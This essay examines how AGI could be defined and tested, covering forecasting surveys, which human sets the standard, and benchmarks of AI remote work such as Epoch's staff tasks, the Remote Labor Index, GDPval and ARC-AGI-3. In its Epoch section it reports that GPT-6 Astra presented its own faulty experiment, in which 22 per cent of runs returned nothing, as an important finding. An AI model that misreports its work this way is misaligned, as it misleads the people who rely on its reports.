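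The same arithmetic applies to people, but an AI that equals them on every task may not equal them over a day, because their mistakes may be distributed differently. Suppose an AI and a human each do 20 tasks a day and get 95 per cent right over the year. The AI makes its mistakes at random, so 36 per cent of its days are faultless. The human gets every task wrong on one day in 20 and makes no mistakes on the others, so 95 per cent of the human's days are faultless. Both would get the same mark on a test of separate tasks.

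Real people fall somewhere between these extremes, but an employer would notice the difference. The claim about tasks can still be true if a day's bookkeeping counts as one task and a year's bookkeeping as another. The examiner then has to set whole jobs, since thousands of short exercises can't show whether the claim is true.

AI researchers have given very different forecasts for tasks and occupations. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116.

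The dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, which is strange, since machines that could do every task would seem able to do every job. Other surveys also found a large gap. In 2016 the dates were 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations, and in 2022 they were 2060 and 2164.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. The questions differed in other ways, too. Only respondents who forecast tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who forecast occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job could easily push a forecast later.

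Wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. On the question about tasks, respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the chance for particular years implied 34 years. So the gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. Many respondents may also think of a job as more than the tasks in it, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

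These forecasts are now old, and the most similar later survey used a different question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel predicted in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records.

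That is far sooner than 2116, but the question left out physical jobs, and the assumption excluded every date after 2100. Someone would have to ask similar respondents both older questions again to find out whether the gap between tasks and occupations has closed.

### Which human?

"As well as a human" could refer to a typical adult, an expert in each field or the best person alive. A typical adult can't draft a valid trust deed, so an AI that can't either would still meet the first standard on that task. The second standard would require it to draft as well as a competent solicitor, and the third as well as the best trusts lawyer in the world.

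Todd prefers to compare AI with specialists, because employers don't hire people at random. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults for a similar reason. Their "Competent AGI" matches the median skilled adult. Higher levels include "Expert AGI", at the 90th percentile, and a superintelligence that outperforms everyone.

Requiring an AI to match even the typical adult in every ability is a stricter test than it sounds. Half of all people are below the median in any one ability. If ten abilities varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median in all ten. The true share is larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one.

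On the strictest reading, an AI must match the experts in every job. An AI that did so would have at least the breadth of any human, so we could very safely call it an AGI. But passing this test is far from necessary for AGI, because no human could pass it, and humans are the only generally accepted example of general intelligence. If an AI failed because it was worse than the best living composer, we would learn almost nothing about whether it was an AGI.

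The standard also has to specify tools and time. One of Todd's readers points out that a mathematician can do much more with a pencil than without one, and even more with Mathematica, a program that does algebra. An AI that writes its own software while solving a problem might beat a mathematician who has only a pencil but lose to one who has Mathematica.

Marcus and Legg argued about the standard in 2023. Legg thought AI wasn't far from meeting his standard of typical human performance. Anticipating objections, he said some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass, and that this showed how much progress there had been.

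Marcus answered that Legg was the one who had changed the standard. In 2022 Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, with five tasks as criteria. Ordinary people could do three of them but not the other two, and Marcus says experts generally found this reasonable at the time. His own definition required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He added that people are bad at long multiplication, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person.

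We often want more from a machine than typical human performance, as the calculator shows. But Legg was describing general intelligence, not the machine we would most like to buy. A person who is bad at long multiplication still has general intelligence, so an AI that disappoints its buyers could have it too. Marcus makes a stronger argument when he says that general intelligence is the ability to cope with new things. Chollet makes the same point, and it applies whichever human sets the standard, because ordinary people deal with unfamiliar situations every day.

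### The claim that AGI has arrived

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of UC San Diego, argued in a Comment in Nature that large language models already had general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the three-player Turing tests.) According to Johnson, who described the Comment for the university, they object to setting standards for machines that few or no humans meet. Nobody knows everything or can do every cognitive task, and very few people make revolutionary discoveries, so in their view an AGI needn't do these things either.

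They also think that general intelligence doesn't require a human-like mind or a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and biases.

Chen and his co-authors propose three tiers of evidence instead of a single test. An AI reaches the lowest tier by reading, writing and conversing adequately, as in a Turing test. The middle tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, which is about as much as we ask of people. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans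 possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

This is a good argument against the strictest reading of "all tasks", but it doesn't settle what a fair standard would be. People lack different skills, such as chemistry or French, but nearly everyone can remember last week and see a job through to the end of the month. Todd argued at about the same time that models were still worse than almost all humans at some things, such as managing a project for more than a couple of days. An AI that solves olympiad problems but can't organise a bathroom renovation has a different kind of gap from a person who never studied chemistry.

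Chen and his co-authors could answer that a person can lose an ability almost everyone has and still be generally intelligent. A patient with severe amnesia can't remember last week, and we still think of the patient as intelligent. That seems right, but most employers would hesitate to put the patient in charge of the renovation, so general intelligence in their sense is far from the ability to do every task.

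In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny that good performance on tasks is sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and that developers often train models on questions much like those in the tests. They also think that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In the 1960s, psychologists taught pigeons to tell photographs with people from those without, and the birds could then sort photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else.

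Their main evidence about language models comes from a study in which people and models judged how reliable news sources were. The two often agreed in their final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment or answer less confidently, while models tended to answer firmly.

The news study is a good reason to distrust a test that scores only the final rating. It is a weaker objection to testing by tasks, because people know when to hold back and an examiner can mark that skill. Similarly, we know the pigeons' skill was narrow because they can't do other things, which a wider range of tasks would have exposed. Some of the model weaknesses that Quattrociocchi and colleagues list will go out of date, but their warning about narrow tests doesn't depend on those weaknesses.

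Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and his co-authors treat people and models as black boxes to compare by their outputs. Engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next token. Vannacci thinks this mechanism sufficiently explains what the models do, without appealing to intelligence. On this view, only behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain would be evidence for AGI.

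No machine could meet this requirement, because every machine, including any future AGI, does what its mechanism makes it do. If neuroscientists fully explained how neurons produce human conversation, we wouldn't decide that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also explains less than Vannacci suggests. We can't infer from it which problems the model can solve, and Leon Bergen says nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

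The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have reached it in one sense and not in another. It adds that people often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, so even readers who accept that current models have general intelligence may hesitate to call them AGI.

The argument picked up again on 6 September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

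Forrester, a consultancy, agreed with Huang and did supply a definition. At the first of its four stages, a "competent" AGI works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. An AI that could do no more than this would be what people used to call narrow AI. Unlike a person who can do only supervised work in one field, it would have no broader abilities outside that work. Forrester's verdict is therefore compatible with the view that AGI is some way off.

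### What a sample of tasks can show

However the tasks and the humans are defined, an examiner can set only some of the tasks. A perfect score puts a limit on how often the AI is likely to fail, but it can't prove that the AI can do every task. If the examiner picks about 300 tasks at random and the AI does them all correctly, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail at no more than 1 per cent of such tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tasks.

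An AI that fails 1 per cent of its tasks might slip up once in every 100 attempts at anything, as people do, or it might do 99 kinds of task perfectly and be unable to do the hundredth. Only the second AI lacks a human ability. When an examiner finds a failure, it is worth setting ten more tasks of the same kind to see whether the AI fails them all.

Showing that an AI is as good as people at a task takes much more work when people sometimes get the task wrong. Suppose the AI and the humans both make mistakes in 5 per cent of ledger entries, and the examiner wants to show that the AI's error rate is at most one percentage point higher than the humans'. To have a four-in-five chance of showing this with 95 per cent confidence, the examiner needs about 5,900 entries from the AI and as many from the humans, for this task alone.

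Random sampling also requires a list to sample from. A pollster can draw names from an electoral register, but no comparable list of tasks exists. "Write a letter" could count as one task, or complaints, condolences and resignations could each count separately. An AI that writes letters well and reads maps badly will score higher if the examiner divides letters more finely than maps.

With people, we handle this by assuming that abilities go together, as they tend to. A recruit who writes a clear report and asks sensible questions can probably also learn the filing system, so a firm doesn't test it. The assumption is much less safe for an AI with full marks in mathematics and none in storing memories. A sample of tasks therefore supports a narrower conclusion about an AI than about a person, at least until we know which of the AI's abilities go together.

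*A Definition of AGI* responds to these problems by describing tasks in general terms and letting examiners choose the questions. Doing well on a particular dataset is usually necessary for passing, but not sufficient, because no set of examples covers a whole task. Examiners should also rephrase questions or set similar new ones, in case the developers trained the AI on the originals. With this flexibility, however, two examiners may give the same AI different scores.

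OpenAI's definition of AGI is easier to check in one respect, because it refers only to "most" economically valuable work. If an AI outperformed humans on 240 tasks in a random sample of 400, the examiner could be 95 per cent confident that it would outperform them on between about 55 and 65 per cent of all such tasks, which is a majority. The examiner would still have to decide how to count work, for example by hours or by wages.

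This question has had commercial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI required a panel of experts to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's right to first use of OpenAI's technology depended partly on when that happened. If its members agreed on how to count work, a panel could settle a claim about most work by testing a large enough sample. For a claim about every task, it could report only how hard it had looked for an exception, as Legg's searchers would after their months with the machine.

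## How AI systems do at remote work

Nobody has tested an AI on every task or run the coworker trial in an office for six months. But several organisations have tested the performance of AI agents (models that use software and work through many steps on their own) on the sort of work that people do remotely. In 2026 the best scores ranged from about 16 per cent of a set of freelance projects to about 82 per cent of the points on one employer's marking scheme.

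### One employer's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks in February 2026, all of which people there had already done. The best agents of the time failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

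In a larger version that Epoch ran in the autumn, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

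In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored AI systems' work against a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The highest-scoring systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

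The models may have earned many of their points on the easier items. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. That error might lose only a few points under a rubric, but it would mislead anyone who relied on the report.

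Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, which is evidently a lower standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

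No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If an employer drops each task once an AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. So the tests show only that AI can't yet do some of Epoch's work to its standard.

A coworker trial based on Epoch's tests would have an employer that knows exactly what it wants from the work. But the tests stop at the first draft. When Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graphic, nobody told it to simplify the next one. A new employee would get that advice in the first week, and by the third month colleagues would notice whether it had made any difference.

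### Projects that clients had paid for

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for many clients on the website Upwork. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the projects took 29 hours on average and cost about $600 each. One client wanted a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features, and another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

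An agent gets the client's brief and files and hands in a finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects. Scale AI calculated that these would have earned it $1,720. That is 1.2 per cent of the roughly $144,000 that all the projects were worth, so Manus must have succeeded mainly with the cheaper ones. A test that weighted jobs by money, as Benjamin Mann's does, would have given it about half the score.

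Of the failed submissions, 45.6 per cent were below a professional standard, and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that ended early or empty folders.

By June 2026 the record was still only 4.17 per cent. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, told Human Resources Director that agents could do parts of a project but could not reliably finish it (*Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, 2026). Asked about the future, Sehwag said, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump".

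Rates jumped in July, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1 per cent, based on only 218 of the 240 projects. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent, still far above the previous record.

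Better models probably account for only part of the rise from 2.5 per cent since 2025. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. In July the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. The July figures are still a better guide to what AI can do, because an employer would choose the best available set-up.

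The work may not have been cheap either, since Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project. If it spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. Somebody would also have had to check the results to find the one in six that was good enough.

Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. But these projects are long for a different reason than a job is, so the result doesn't show that an AI could handle months of work. Animating earbuds takes 60 hours because it involves many small details that all follow from one fixed brief. In a job, the client might see the first animation and decide that the earbuds should be green. The index doesn't test this kind of exchange, because the agent can't ask the client a question or respond to a complaint.

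### Professionals comparing two pieces of work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers more kinds of office work. Experts devised its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment, and in another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes a report on an insurance claim.

A professional then compares the AI's version with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. This is close to the audition behind a screen.

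Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* gives the first leader, Claude Opus 4.1, a score of 47 per cent. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to that of human experts in 60 per cent of comparisons, called 14 per cent a tie, and preferred the experts' work in only about a quarter.

A count of preferences doesn't show how bad the losing work was, though. A slightly clumsy email and a quote with the wrong price each count as one loss, but the wrong price would matter more to the firm over six months.

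GDPval also gives the worker exactly what the task requires. The company Mercor built a harder test, APEX-Agents, with 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It mixes the files an agent needs with duplicates and half-finished work on other projects, much as they would be in a real office. The best score was 30 per cent in February. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* has since listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 per cent, but Mercor has also released a new version of the benchmark, so the two figures may not be comparable. The tasks take a person about two hours, so they don't test whether an agent can keep track of what it agreed to a month earlier.

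### A simulated day at the office

ORGWorld is closer to a real job because an agent must work through a simulated nine-hour day. The agent's responsibilities change during the day, and it must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent. Of the 18 models tested, 13 completed fewer than 20 per cent.

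If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would have a 16 per cent chance of getting through a five-day week without failing. The firm of ten stays open for about 125 working days. Colleagues would help it recover from a failed day, but they would also have to deal with the consequences, such as a customer still waiting for an answer. A benchmark made of separate days can't include the help or the consequences.

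### A whole research project

AI can already do several parts of AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, mention software engineering, making datasets, and searching for ways to improve a defined score. A whole project seems to be much harder. To test this, they asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement. The test covered only one paper, and most human researchers would probably not have matched it either. Still, a lab that wanted to replace its research staff would need agents that can decide what to try next as well as write code.

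### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | The work | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's staff tasks | Five kinds of work at one employer | Points on the employer's rubric | About 82% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, 29 hours on average | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks, about 7 hours | A professional prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
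| APEX-Agents | Tasks in banking, consulting and law, about 2 hours | Facts on a rubric, which an AI checks | 75.5% (2026) |
| ORGWorld | Simulated nine-hour workdays | Completing the day | 69.6% (December 2026) |

An AI's measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Suppose a client will accept a piece of work only if it meets all ten items on a list, and an AI has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each one. If the items are independent, the AI will average 82 per cent when scored by item but produce acceptable work only 14 per cent of the time. Real items aren't independent, but the example shows how an AI could do very well on a rubric and still rarely produce anything the client would pay for.

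The amount of context may matter less. Brand and Burnham compared the designs of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index and found that both supply everything the worker needs. Windfall Trust, however, regards the Remote Labor Index's freelance briefs as vague and attributes much of the gap between the two benchmarks to GDPval's detailed instructions. Brand and Burnham suggest that the freelance projects are harder because they take longer and because models are worse with images and sound than with text. In the July results, agents did no worse on the longer projects, which counts against length as an explanation. The most likely reason is therefore the kind of work. A remote bookkeeper writes emails and fills in spreadsheets, so GDPval is probably the better guide for that job.

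The choice of grader can matter even more. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with the human evaluators about four older models. On newer models, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but not for deciding whether the work is good enough to sell.

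A careless judge could miss the flaw in one of GPT-5.5's projects. The client wanted a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a misshapen 3D model that looked nothing like it. Nobody would discover this without opening the model in the right software. In a coworker trial, somebody would soon have to build on the model and would notice the problem even if they weren't grading it. An AI judge that checks facts against a fixed list, as in APEX-Agents, has an easier job and is less likely to be fooled this way.

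None of the benchmarks lets an agent and a client discuss the work before the graders see it. Discussion would probably help the AI in some cases, because a client could correct a misunderstanding early. It could also reveal an AI that agrees with each correction and then repeats the mistake.

### The claims of September 2026

Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called the release of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era". Brockman thought people might one day see this as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

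The AGI Society, which is connected with an AGI conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, test or threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The society therefore reviewed the available evidence on each test instead of judging Astra by just one.

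OpenAI's own results for Astra were uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software, it scored 72.6 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an average time of roughly 40 minutes for these computer tasks, down from 75 for an earlier model. These scores can't be compared with human performance unless people attempt the same tasks, but they do show that Astra's skill at mathematics was a poor guide to how well it could use a computer.

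Epoch's results, which came out a month later, are the most direct evidence of how well Astra could do remote work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back everything the model submitted, so Astra wasn't AGI if the term means an AI that a firm could employ in place of its staff. But Huang and Brockman could well have been right if AGI means general intelligence in the sense used by Chen and his co-authors, who had already attributed it to weaker models.

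Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, took an intermediate position on a later model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined an AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks they can do on a computer, and judged that the model was "almost" there. Mollick deliberately left dealing with other people out of this definition. It also excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A remote coworker spends much of the week dealing with other people, so an AI that fully met the definition might still be unable to do the job.

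### Games without instructions

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, the organisation François Chollet co-founded. The test puts an AI into a series of small, unfamiliar game worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. The AI has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves, and it scores higher if it uses fewer of them. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored less than 1 per cent.

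Six months later Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard software.

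The standard software is better for ranking models because it treats all companies' models alike. The higher score seems more relevant to what Astra can do, because a person can remember the reason for each move when making the next, and a firm that employed Astra would certainly use the adapter.

ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI. It designed the test to measure progress towards AI that learns new skills efficiently, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. Ordinary people can solve the games, so failure to learn them would be good evidence that an AI wasn't an AGI. Success is much less conclusive. Astra could learn almost every game, but when it worked for Epoch, it mistook its own faulty experiment for a discovery. In the games, a bad move soon has a visible effect, but Astra got no sign in Epoch's experiment that its limit was too low.

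### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

In his reply to Huang, Gary Marcus cited a list of ten tasks he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. They agreed on odds of 10:1, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. The AGI Society reports that both men regarded success on eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or novel and learning the basics of a new video game. Others are professional work, such as writing biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything, producing 10,000 lines of working code, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining three are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel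 Prize.

Several readers objected that hardly any human could do the last three tasks. An AI may fail only two of the ten, so it must do at least one of those three to win the bet. Passing is therefore a poor necessary condition for AGI, because almost every person would fail. It is more convincing as a sufficient condition, since an AI that could do eight such different tasks would have very broad abilities. But another reader pointed out that the rules don't say how often the AI must succeed, and a single legal brief without an invented case might be luck.

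By the autumn of 2026 there was relevant evidence on a few of the tasks. Astra had formalised and checked another OpenAI model's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and this is a very demanding example of converting a proof. In an Epoch test that Mantell and Stewart describe, Astra won 35 per cent of its games at the hardest setting of *Slay the Spire 2*, which had come out that year. The best human players win about 95 per cent, but the bet requires only the basics. The judges have broad discretion and could reasonably decide either way on whether such results are enough.

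One reader suggested adding a different kind of task to the list, doing everything an IT department does for a month without human help. That would include calming users who can't explain what is wrong, planning updates, and handling failed ones. This is closer to a remote colleague's work than any of the ten tasks on the list.

### Which tests anyone had run

In its report, the AGI Society could cite only results for earlier GPT models on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by pointing to how they built it. The table covers both tests, along with the main tests of work and general ability, and includes later results.

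| Test | Had GPT-6 Astra taken it? |
|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | No; GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had |
| Lovelace Test | No; the evidence concerned earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes: 62.7%, or 99.9% with the adapter |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Yes: 65% in October |
| Ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* | No published score; GPT-5 had 57% |
| Remote Labor Index | Not in the July results; GPT-5.5 had 6.3% |
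| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Evidence on some, but no ruling from the judges |
| Nilsson's employment test | Only in part, through benchmarks of work tasks |
| Ng's and Mann's tests | Apparently nobody had run them |
| Remote coworker test | Nobody had run it |

GPT-6 Astra had mostly taken tests that a computer can mark or a small team can grade in a few weeks. An employment test or a coworker trial takes months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Astra already had a successor in November.

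The AGI Society warns against filling the gaps in the table with results from other models. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the result doesn't show that Astra could have found it. A firm could connect several models and let them work under one name, and the other staff would have no reason to mind. But somebody would have to test the combination, because each model might be excellent at its own part of a job and still pass the wrong figures to the next.
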